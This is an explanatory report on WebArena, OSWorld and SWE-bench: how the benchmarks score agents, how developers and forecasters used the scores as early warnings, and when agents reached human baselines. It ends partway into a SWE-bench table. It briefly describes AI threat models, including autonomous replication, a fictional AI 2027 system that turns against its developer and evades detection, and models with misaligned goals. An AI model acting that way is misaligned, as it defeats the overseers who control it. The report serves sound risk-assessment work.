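# The saturation of web, computer-use and coding agent benchmarks, and their value as early warnings

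## What do WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench ask an agent to do?

WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench are benchmarks (public sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) for AI systems that do work on a computer. WebArena tests whether a system can operate websites, OSWorld whether it can use a desktop computer, and SWE-bench whether it can repair software. Research teams based mostly at universities released all three between July 2023 and April 2024. The best system in each original paper completed 14.41% of the tasks on WebArena, 12.24% on OSWorld and 1.96% on SWE-bench. Within about three years, the leading systems had approached or passed the human or practical ceiling on these tests. Meanwhile, AI developers and safety researchers had begun to treat the scores as signs of how much AI could do on its own.

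### Agents, scaffolds and checkers

A language model by itself takes in text (often images too) and produces text, so it cannot press a button. An *agent* is a language model that acts in repeated steps to finish a task. It receives a description of what is on the computer, replies with an action such as a click, a command or a code edit, and receives the result. It repeats this until it ends the attempt or reaches the maximum number of steps, called the *step budget*.

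The *scaffold* is the software around the model. It gives the model instructions, tools and some memory of what it has already tried, turns the model's text into real actions, and runs the loop. Developers can use different models in the same scaffold. *Agent S* (2024), for example, tested its scaffold for desktop work on OSWorld with both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The same model can also get very different scores in different scaffolds. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold that looked up relevant files for it and 28.3% with a later one, CodeR. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

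The last piece is the *checker*, usually a program and occasionally another language model, which determines whether the agent has done the task. The score is the share of tasks the checker marks as done. No person reviews the agent's work, so the meaning of a score depends heavily on what the checkers test.

### WebArena: operating websites

Zhou, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built *WebArena* (2023) to be a realistic and repeatable test. Many earlier environments were simplified imitations of websites, and some held only pages saved in advance. Many also graded agents by comparing their actions with a reference sequence, which penalizes agents that reach the right result another way. Live websites would have been realistic, but they change from day to day and many block automated visitors.

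WebArena hosts its own copies of websites. The researchers reviewed about 200 examples from their own browser histories, chose four common kinds of site, and built a working version of each: an online shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum filled with Reddit posts, a copy of the software-collaboration site GitLab, and the back office of an online store. They added a map, a calculator, a notepad, an offline Wikipedia and some user manuals. Anyone can download the collection, and restarting a site returns it to its original state in a minute or less.

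WebArena has 812 tasks written from 241 templates. A template is an instruction with blanks, such as a request to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, with the site names left blank. Tasks from the same template can differ a good deal in difficulty. Copying one named code repository takes a few clicks, while copying every repository that belongs to Facebook requires repeating those steps for each one.

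One of the tasks is to post a question on the forum asking whether one needs a car in New York City. The agent starts logged in as an active forum user. The scaffold gives the model the instruction, the current page's address and the page's content. In the original experiments, this content was an accessibility tree, a text outline like those screen readers use, with a number beside each button, link and field. The model replies with an action, such as clicking on item 1582, and the browser carries it out and returns the new page. To succeed, the agent has to find the New York section, fill in the form for a new post, submit it and then issue a stop command. Attempts were limited to 30 steps, and the scaffold ended an attempt early if the agent repeated one action more than three times on an unchanged page or produced three invalid actions in a row.

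The checker then finds the newest post and tests whether its address contains "/f/nyc", the forum's New York section, and whether its text contains "a car in NYC". If both are true, the agent has succeeded. The checker ignores the steps the agent took and the rest of the post.

The check depends on the task. When the user wants an answer in words, the checker compares text. The name of the customer with the most cancelled orders must match exactly, but if the user asks for a customer's name and email address, both only need to appear somewhere in the reply. Some answers can be written in many ways, such as "2h58min" or "2 hours and 58 minutes" for a walking time, so GPT-4 judges whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues compared 40 of these judgments with their own and agreed with 39. When the task is to reach a particular page, the checker looks at the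 URL where the agent ended up. When the task is to change something, as in the forum example, a small program inspects the page or the site's database.

A few tasks are impossible, such as giving the shop's telephone number when the site does not list one, and the correct response is "N/A". Results were sensitive to how the instructions covered these tasks. The original instructions told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Deleting that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%.

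### OSWorld: using a desktop computer

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) created *OSWorld* to test agents on a whole computer rather than just a browser, including on tasks that span several applications, because earlier interactive tests confined the agent to one application or field. The project comes from XLANG, a group at the University of Hong Kong, with partners at Carnegie Mellon, Salesforce Research and the University of Waterloo. XLANG says it aims to build agents that let people without technical training use ordinary language to operate databases, software and robots.

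OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. They cover web browsing, email, video playback, image editing, programming, office documents and system settings. Of these, 268 involve a single application and 101 involve several. The researchers drew many of the tasks from forums, tutorials and how-to sites. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours over three months writing and checking them. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, which the software can restore to a saved state before every attempt. Many tasks begin partway through a piece of work, with files already open, as requests for help usually do.

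In one OSWorld task, the user wants help with "getting rid of all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". The wording is deliberately untechnical, so the agent has to work out that the user means cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser to recognise visitors. The agent receives a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a structured text description of what is on the screen), or both. It replies with a line of code that controls the mouse or keyboard, such as a click 300 pixels across and 540 down. One way to find the cookies is through Chrome's settings, which list the data that each site has stored. The agent signals DONE when it thinks it has finished, and it can also signal WAIT, or FAIL if it judges the task impossible.

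The checker then uses one function to copy the cookie data out of the virtual machine and another to test whether Amazon's cookies are gone. An agent that reports success while the cookies are still there scores zero. Because the tasks vary so much, OSWorld has 134 different evaluation functions. For a spreadsheet task, the checker may compare the finished file with a reference file, and for a change of settings, it may read the application's configuration. Some tasks depend on facts that change, such as the number of citations a scientific paper has received, so the checker looks up the value at the time of grading. Thirty tasks are impossible, and an agent gets credit for saying so. A checker can also give partial credit.

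Inspecting the final state can miss damage the agent did along the way. For example, an agent that deleted every cookie on the computer in order to remove Amazon's might well pass. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers test whether the agent completed the task and do little to catch unnecessary damage, because they found no efficient way to detect hidden side effects in something as complicated as a full computer.

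The original OSWorld experiments limited agents to 15 steps per task, which the researchers considered enough for most tasks. Later developers often allowed more. The independent leaderboard Steel.dev lists 50-step results for OpenAI's Operator and for Agent S2, a successor to Agent S. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and may break when network conditions change, so developers may leave them out and report a score on the other 361, according to the project's website, XLANG's *OSWorld*. Two OSWorld scores may therefore be based on different step limits and slightly different sets of tasks.

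### SWE-bench: repairing software

In late 2023, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) described existing benchmarks as saturated and criticized coding tests such as HumanEval for consisting mostly of self-contained puzzles with solutions a few lines long. Professional programmers, by contrast, spend much of their time finding the small part of a large program that is causing trouble and changing it without breaking the rest.

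SWE-bench draws its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users there file *issues*, which report bugs or ask for features, and programmers submit *pull requests*, which propose changes to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in the Python programming language. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, more than half of them from two projects, the web framework Django (850) and the algebra system SymPy (386).

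The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines. The original human change, called the *gold patch*, averages 32.8 lines, but a few very large patches raise that average. The typical gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function.

In one task, for example, a user of Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, had reported that two options for making charts share an axis accepted True and False but produced an error when given 1 and 0, which Python normally treats as equivalent. Given the issue and the relevant code, Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote a patch that added 1 and 0 to the accepted values. The human programmer had instead treated anything other than a text string as a true-or-false value.

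SWE-bench grades the model's patch by running tests, not by comparing it with the human's patch. The grading software restores the repository to its state before the human fix, adds the tests from the human's pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. In this case, one test had failed on the old code and now had to pass (a *fail-to-pass* test). Another 39 had passed before and had to keep passing (*pass-to-pass* tests), to check that the patch had broken nothing. Claude 2's patch passed all 40, so the task counted as resolved. A single failure would have meant no credit. The model does not see the grading tests, as OpenAI notes, so it has to infer what they require from the issue and the code. Passing them also doesn't prove that the code is good. Jimenez and colleagues found that the models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than a human's.

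Claude 2 read the files that the researchers supplied (in this example, the files that the human had edited) and wrote one patch. It was not acting as an agent, because it took no repeated steps and ran no code. For the main result of 1.96%, a keyword search chose the files instead. The paper left agents to future work, and they soon became the normal way to take the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a procedure in which the model explores the repository and edits it before the tests run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses 484 tasks from a later 500-task version that human reviewers had screened, and it substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Scores from 2023 and 2026 therefore come from rather different tests, although the benchmark has kept its name.

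### Leaderboards and saturation

Developers publish their results on *leaderboards*, public tables that rank systems by score. The entries in a table can be different kinds of system. The Verified leaderboard on the SWE-bench website includes both simple agents and systems that make several attempts at a task and review them, while a separate "Bash Only" table compares the language models themselves. XLANG distinguishes general models, models trained specifically for computer use, and frameworks that combine several models. For its verified table, XLANG runs the developer's agent itself or accepts detailed records of the run from institutions it trusts.

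A benchmark is *saturated* when it no longer separates the best systems, which can happen well below a perfect score. If the five best agents all scored about 80%, and improvements in the underlying models no longer reliably changed their order, the benchmark would be saturated with a fifth of its tasks unsolved. A benchmark on which one agent scored 99% and its nearest rivals 70% would not be saturated, because it would still separate them. On OSWorld, one task is worth 0.27 percentage points, so a lead of that size may be due to luck on a single task.

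Scores can also stall below 100% because some tasks are close to impossible to pass. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue was about why the software ignored a certain setting, but the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that human programmers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see. An agent could therefore understand the problem and still fail. Scores can also lose their meaning without being crowded near the top. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark because they increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

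All three benchmarks are general tests of capability, and their makers designed none of them to measure danger. Zhou and colleagues built WebArena because they wanted agents that could manage everyday tasks on the web. Xie and colleagues, who built OSWorld, discuss the possible misuse of desktop agents, but say that the field has no reliable way to assess the safety of an agent developed in an isolated environment. Jimenez and colleagues say in an appendix that they hope SWE-bench might help researchers develop safeguards for automated programming, but this doesn't affect what the benchmark scores.

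A system that can finish long computer tasks without help could also do such work for someone with bad intentions, or in ways its operators neither want nor notice. A test of autonomous work might therefore show, before any harm occurs, that such a system is getting closer.

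## How did their scores come to be used as warnings of risk?

Some of the harms that worry AI developers would require a system to do long technical work with little or no human help. Anthropic is concerned about systems that could do a large share of AI research by themselves, which might speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk could not keep up. OpenAI has tested for "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model becomes more capable by acquiring resources in the real world. Both AI research and this kind of replication would probably take many hours of writing code, operating computers and recovering from mistakes.

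Developers cannot easily test for such harms directly. Letting a model try to spread across the internet would be reckless, and a realistic imitation of a research job is expensive to build. So they test for skills that the harm would require. For example, an agent doing AI research would have to find and fix faults in unfamiliar code, a skill developers can test harmlessly by having it repair a bug in Django.

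If the score rises, the dangerous ability may be getting closer. If it stays low, that is some reassurance, because a model that cannot fix a one-hour bug probably cannot run a research project. A low score is stronger evidence than a rising one, because fixing bugs may be necessary for automating research but is far from sufficient. This reasoning holds only if the benchmark measures the skill properly.

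### Rule-outs, triggers and trend lines

In a *rule-out test*, a developer treats a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The main danger is underestimating the model, so a capable agent must be able to score highly. If the checkers wrongly rejected every solution to 30% of the tasks, a perfect agent would score only 70%. The developer also has to elicit the model's best performance, because a weak scaffold can make a low score misleading. GPT-4, for example, improved tenfold with a better scaffold. Because outside programmers keep improving scaffolds, OpenAI planned to repeat its tests before, during and after training.

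A *trigger* is a score at which a developer commits to some response, such as running harder tests or strengthening security. The score does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. A false alarm leads to some extra work, but missing a real danger could be far worse, so a cautious developer would set the trigger low. The trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. If better security takes a year to build, a trigger reached six months before the danger arrives is too late.

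To set a sensible threshold for a warning, a developer needs to know how often automatic scoring passes bad work or fails good work. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously, gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (METR, 2025). The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because of problems with tests, formatting or general quality. Automatic scoring may therefore overestimate what agents can do in practice, and a warning based on it may come too early.

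A *trend line* uses past scores to forecast when some ability will arrive. This requires scores that are comparable over time and a known saturation point, the score at which the benchmark stops registering improvement. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a commenter described a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The method converted Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% to 6 hours and Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published it because, without a known saturation point, the results "could really be anything". Near that point, a few more solved tasks can change the forecast greatly.

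### OpenAI's "Medium" level

OpenAI built the human-screened SWE-bench Verified partly as a safety test. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for tracking catastrophic risks, originally rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas, including Model Autonomy. In August 2024, OpenAI described autonomous software engineering as a "key component" of the Medium level of Model Autonomy. It had found that SWE-bench scores understated models' abilities because some tasks were nearly impossible. When a company wants to rule out a capability, understating it is more dangerous than overstating it.

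The announcement gave no SWE-bench score at which a model would be rated Medium. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the rating and cautioned that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of what Medium meant. It also thought that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, which could raise their scores.

A Medium rating for autonomy was a reason to pay attention, but it would not have stopped a release. Under the 2023 beta framework, OpenAI could deploy any model that it rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing any model rated High or below.

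OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores in the system card for its o1 model, a document describing the model and the tests OpenAI had run on it. The model solved 40.9% of the tasks, and an earlier preview version solved 41.3%. In the same part of the card, OpenAI described separate tests of whether a model could acquire resources, which it considered a necessary step towards dangerous autonomy. It added that better scaffolds, more computation or further training would probably raise o1's coding score.

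OpenAI's Model Autonomy rating rose from Low to Medium in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The company then abandoned the four-level scale, and the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

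The revision also split up the old autonomy category. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a formally tracked area of its own. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "Research Categories", which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines as areas that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The revision ended the Medium level that SWE-bench Verified was supposed to help measure, eight months after the benchmark's release. When OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, it still described tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of the framework.

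### Anthropic's hard subset

Anthropic set a numerical threshold under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. In 2025 the company tracked three levels of autonomy. The highest was the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. The next was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The lowest, which the company called a checkpoint, was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

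The checkpoint was designed to prompt action before more capable models arrived. By the time its models reached the checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against model theft, and to have a better account of the dangers that more capable models would pose.

To measure progress towards the checkpoint, Anthropic used the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's reviewers had estimated would take a developer more than an hour. OpenAI had labelled 45 tasks this way, and Anthropic initially used 42 that it considered valid. The threshold was solving more than 50% of them, averaged over ten runs. Many of these tasks may be shorter than the two-to-eight-hour work that the checkpoint describes. That makes them suitable for ruling out that a model has reached the checkpoint, because a model that fails at shorter tasks is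 unlikely to manage longer ones.

| Model | Average tasks solved | Share | Needed to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | more than 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | more than 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% | more than 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% | more than 22.5 |

The last row isn't quite comparable with the others because Anthropic added three tasks. Depending on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on those three, it scored between 41% and 49% on the original 42. That could be slightly worse than Opus 4.1 or clearly better, but it is below the line either way. Any faulty tasks would also have made the line harder to cross. If nine of the 45 were impossible, for instance, a model would have needed to solve over 62% of the rest.

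Anthropic's second checkpoint test, a task written by METR, gave a different result. The agent has to write an efficient program that removes near-duplicate lines from a large file, and Anthropic set the threshold at a 20% success rate. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both exceeded the threshold. The company declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the capability. In its system card for Sonnet 4.5, the SWE-bench subset was the only checkpoint test left.

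Sonnet 4.5 was still about two tasks short of the line in September 2025. Yet Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the company's models as "arguably" at the checkpoint already, and reports that Anthropic had met the ASL-3 Security Standard. The company had therefore made its judgment and taken the main precaution before the score reached the line. To assess whether Sonnet 4.5 could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied on its own research tasks and a survey of seven staff members, none of whom thought it could.

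Anthropic still included the subset among its AI research evaluations in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The Center for AI Safety's dashboard

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, publishes an AI Dashboard that compares leading models. No score on it obliges a developer to act. CAIS tracked SWE-bench Verified until models approached the ceiling, then replaced it with a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The purpose, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, is to monitor progress and "ground AI safety discussions".

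CAIS runs all the models in the same simple scaffold, which gives them a command line and no special tools. This makes the scores more comparable, but it can also understate what a model can do. In this scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3%. When CAIS switched to Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, the two models scored 54.7% and 50.7%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 4. A uniform scaffold is reasonable for tracking a trend, but it could be a poor choice for a test meant to rule out risk, since a person who wanted to misuse GPT-5.4 mini could use Codex.

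The dashboard also separates capability from risk. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* gave Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest score on the risk index and called it the safest frontier model at the time. It also listed the model 0.2 points ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench. CAIS evidently did not think a higher coding score in itself made a model more dangerous.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

Forecasters used the same benchmarks to estimate how soon more dangerous systems might arrive. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research and, during 2027, creates systems that surpass humans at everything. One of these systems turns against the company. The scenario's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores.

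*AI 2027* uses scores on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified as early milestones. In the scenario, agents score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-1, scores 80% on OSWorld. It finishes training in late 2025 but isn't released to the public until early 2026, so the scenario implies that OpenBrain privately has a model scoring about 80% by December 2025. To estimate the more important date, when AI would outperform the best human programmers, the forecasters instead used the trend in METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete.

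The OSWorld forecast for mid-2025 was somewhat early. In July, the forum post *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) put the best score at 45.2%. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August, but agreed that people should lengthen their timelines slightly in light of the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored about 61% on 29 September, and Agent S3, a scaffold using OpenAI's GPT-5, reached about 70% on 3 October. According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), the forecast score was reached weeks rather than months late.

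A commenter pointed out that the forecast referred to the original OSWorld, while the autumn scores came from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version. Operator's score had fallen from 38% to 31% between the two versions, while Claude Sonnet 3.7's had risen from 28% to 36%, so there was no simple way to convert scores from one version to the other. The commenter initially estimated that the best score on the original version might be only about 56%, which would have made the miss much larger, but later withdrew the claim that progress was obviously behind.

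The best OSWorld score by the end of 2025 was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's analysis of a survey in which 421 people had forecast AI progress that year. The median forecast was 60%, which was too low. *AI 2027* had forecast 80%, which was too high compared with the best public score, but its forecast was for a model still inside a company, and public scores cannot show what developers had achieved privately.

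SWE-bench Verified scores rose more slowly than either group expected. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, against a median survey forecast of 88%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which assesses the project's own scenario, compares a forecast of 85% for mid-2025 with an actual score of 74.5%. But Anthropic had already reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 when it made several attempts at each task and selected one, and counting that score would reduce the miss from about 10 points to about 5.

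AI Futures Project used these comparisons to update its estimate of when the danger would arrive. It calculated that progress across all its numerical forecasts, which also covered revenue and computing power, was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

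### The case against using ordinary tasks

Nobody tries to stop the agent in these benchmarks when it is, for example, repairing Matplotlib. In *AI 2027*, a system that escaped its developer would have to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection while people tried to stop it. Epoch AI concluded in a review of OSWorld that saturating the benchmark would mean a model could carry out simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer, but such tasks are much easier than defeating a security team.

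This is a good objection to treating a high score as proof of danger, but it is weaker against a rule-out test, where the lack of an opponent makes the task easier. If an agent cannot use a computer when nobody interferes, it is unlikely to manage when somebody does. The inference still assumes that the harmful task requires the tested skill, and that the skills involved improve together. The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis overestimated 2025 progress on SWE-bench Verified by 7 points, but underestimated it by 20 on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Anyone using the coding score as a proxy for hacking skills would have underestimated the risk.

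Failing these tasks also has no consequences. An agent that botches an OSWorld task gets a clean machine for its next attempt, whereas a real attacker might get only one chance before setting off an alarm. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at each step would complete ten such steps in a row only about 35% of the time. But many harmful activities allow plenty of attempts. Someone running a thousand copies of an agent might need only a few to succeed, in which case the average success rate would understate the danger.

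Finally, a benchmark gives the agent its goal, so the score cannot show what the agent would try to do on its own. *AI 2027* makes this point about its fictional tests, which show that a model could copy itself and survive outside the company, but not whether it would "want" to. This matters less for misuse, where a person supplies the intent, but developers need other evidence to assess the risk that a model pursues goals of its own. Anthropic has committed to providing such evidence once its models can fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. It will write a case that identifies the main risks from misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them.

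## How fast did agents reach the human scores?

On OSWorld, the best agents rose from 12.24% to just above the human baseline of 72.36% in about 20 months. On WebArena, which is nine months older, the best published score is about 74%, still below the 78.24% that people achieved. Nobody measured how well people do on SWE-bench, but the best score on its Verified version reached 96.0% in July 2026.

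The exact dates depend on which scores one accepts. Most published scores are self-reported, meaning the developer tested its own system. The scores on XLANG's verified OSWorld board have had an outside check.

### How researchers measured human performance

For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues asked five computer science graduate students to attempt 170 tasks, each from a different template. The students completed 133, or 78.24%. About half of their failures were slips, such as misreading the request, leaving a form partly filled in, or giving only a name when the task asked for a name and an email address. An agent could therefore beat these students partly by being more careful. Because the sample was only 170 tasks, the students' score also has a margin of error of about six points, so an agent that scores 74% on the whole benchmark might be about as good as they were.

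The people Xie and colleagues tested on all 369 OSWorld tasks were also computer science students. They had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before. They completed 267 tasks, or 72.36%, and the median task took just under two minutes. Someone who edits images every day would presumably have done better on the image-editing tasks, so the baseline is closer to a capable newcomer's performance than to an expert's.

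Xie and colleagues also tested people on 100 WebArena tasks, and the participants completed 88% of them. That is ten points higher than Zhou and colleagues had found with different people and a different sample of tasks. The best WebArena agent is still about 14 points below the 88% score.

*Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) compared agents' scores on the repaired benchmark with the human score of about 72% from the original study, without measuring a new human baseline. Some of the repairs fixed checkers that had rejected correct work. If those checkers had also unfairly failed some of the students in the original study, people would score higher on the repaired version, and agents would have passed them later than the dates below suggest.

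SWE-bench has no comparable human baseline. In one sense the human score is 100%, since a programmer solved the problem behind every task. But that programmer often knew the project well, could discuss the problem with colleagues, and had no fixed time limit. According to Epoch AI, 93 software developers reviewed the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, three per task. They judged whether each description was clear and the tests were fair, and estimated that 455 of the 500 tasks would take an hour or less to fix, but nobody scored them on solving the tasks. A score of 96% therefore means that a model passed nearly all of a set of mostly short repairs.

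Agents could also be compared with the score that a skilled programmer would get without seeing the hidden tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in about 82 (59.4%). A programmer who failed all of those and passed everything else would score about 84%. Models have since scored well above that, but OpenAI found that models could reproduce some of the solutions from their training data, so the higher scores may not mean that they are better programmers.

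### WebArena: close to the baseline

The record on the original version of WebArena rose as follows.

| Date | System | Score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | 14.41% | Zhou and colleagues |
| April 2024 | SteP | 33.5% | Developer |
| August 2024 | Jace.AI | 57.1% | Developer |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | 58.1% | Developer |
| February 2025 | IBM CUGA | 61.7% | Developer |
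| September 2025 | DeepSky Agent | 66.9% | Developer |
| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | 68.0% | Developer |
| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | 71.2% | Developer |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | 71.6% | Developer |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | 74.3% | Developer |

The evidence behind these scores varies. Steel.dev found public code for WebTactix, but it found no code for DeepSky Agent and no public source except the tracker that listed the score. Since September 2024, the WebArena team has required new submissions to include a record of every step, which lets others inspect the runs.

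The WebTactix figure of 74.3% also leaves out 13 tasks. The system passed 594 tasks and failed 205. Counting the missing 13 as failures would lower the score to 73.2%.

No system on Steel.dev's WebArena list had scored above 78.24% by late November 2026, perhaps partly because developers have lost interest in the benchmark. The top four entries use models released in 2025, and none of the top 20 uses a leading model that Anthropic or OpenAI released in 2026. Anthropic included WebArena in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but neither its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 nor its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes the test.

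Some developers still report it. In October 2026, NVIDIA published a score of 50.9% for a compressed version of its Nemotron 3.5 Bolt model, with a limit of 100 steps instead of the original 30. A stronger model might well pass the human baseline if tested.

### OSWorld: past the baseline

In the table below, scores marked "XLANG board" are XLANG's official results, as reproduced in the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) by the AI company Yutori. Scores marked "Developer" are self-reported, and Steel.dev collects most of them.

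| Date | System | Score | Version | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best system in the original paper | 12.24% | Original | Xie and colleagues |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | 38.1% | Original | Developer |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.76% | Verified | XLANG board |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts | 69.9% | Verified | XLANG board |
| October 2025 | OSAgent | 76.3% | Listed as Verified | Developer |
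| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts | 72.6% | Verified | XLANG board |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | Verified | Developer |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | Verified | XLANG board |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified | Developer |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Verified | XLANG board |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | Verified | XLANG board |
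| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 85.0% | Verified | Developer |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Verified | XLANG board |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified | XLANG board |

The two versions are easy to confuse. Anthropic had to change every mention of "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 a day after the model's release, according to the card's changelog.

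OSAgent was the first agent to score above the human baseline, in October 2025. Its developer reported the score itself and had trained the agent on OSWorld's own virtual machines, so this is weak evidence that agents in general had caught up. Agent S3 was the first to pass the baseline on XLANG's leaderboard, with 72.6% on 11 December. It beat the students by less than a single task adds to the score, and it had made ten attempts at each task and chosen one.

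HIPPO Agent passed the baseline on the official board in February 2026 on a single attempt. Like many of the higher entries, it could run code as well as use the mouse and keyboard. The first models to pass on the board without code or a larger agent framework were Kimi K2.6, with 73.1%, and Holo3, whose entries are both dated 20 April. By developers' own reports, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had already done so in February and March. It is therefore reasonable to say that agents matched the students on a single attempt in early 2026.

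When a developer and XLANG tested the same model with the same number of steps, they got similar results. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported 61.4% and XLANG reported 62.9%. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 85.0% and 86.0%. This agreement is some reason to trust Anthropic's other OSWorld scores, but not necessarily those of companies whose results nobody has repeated.

### How the test conditions move an OSWorld score

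A larger step budget can change a score a lot. On XLANG's board, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. OpenAI's o3 scored 9.1%, 17.2% and 23.0% with the same budgets. But Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 43.9% with 50 steps to 41.4% with 100.

Larger step budgets also made OSWorld's early progress look faster than it was. CoACT-1 scored 60.76% with 150 steps, but 39.8% with the 15 steps allowed in the original experiments. The lower score is still more than three times the original record, and in November 2025 another system, GBOX Agent, reached 64.2% within 15 steps. Agents did improve quickly under the original limit, but in mid-2025 they were further from the human baseline under that limit than the 60.76% score suggested.

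With GPT-5, Agent S3 averaged 62.6% when it tried each task once and scored 69.9% when it could choose from ten attempts. The ten-attempt score is a fair measure of what a system can achieve with more computing power. It is less fair to compare it with the score of a person using an ordinary computer, where it may be impossible to undo a sent email or a deleted file before trying again.

Scores also depend on the scaffold. On XLANG's board, o3 never exceeded 23.0% by itself but reached 56.0% inside Agent S2.5. Even small technical changes can add several points. Anthropic fixed a bug in the tool its models used to zoom in on the screen and raised the output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). It then retested Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that it had been underreporting the model's performance. Steel.dev lists the old score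 as 79.6% and the new one as 85.4%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on XLANG's leaderboard, just below the human baseline, but 78.5% in Anthropic's revised setup and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent. Whether it reached the human baseline therefore depended on the software around it.

### SWE-bench: from 2% to 96%

| Date | System | Score | Version | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Original | Jimenez and colleagues |
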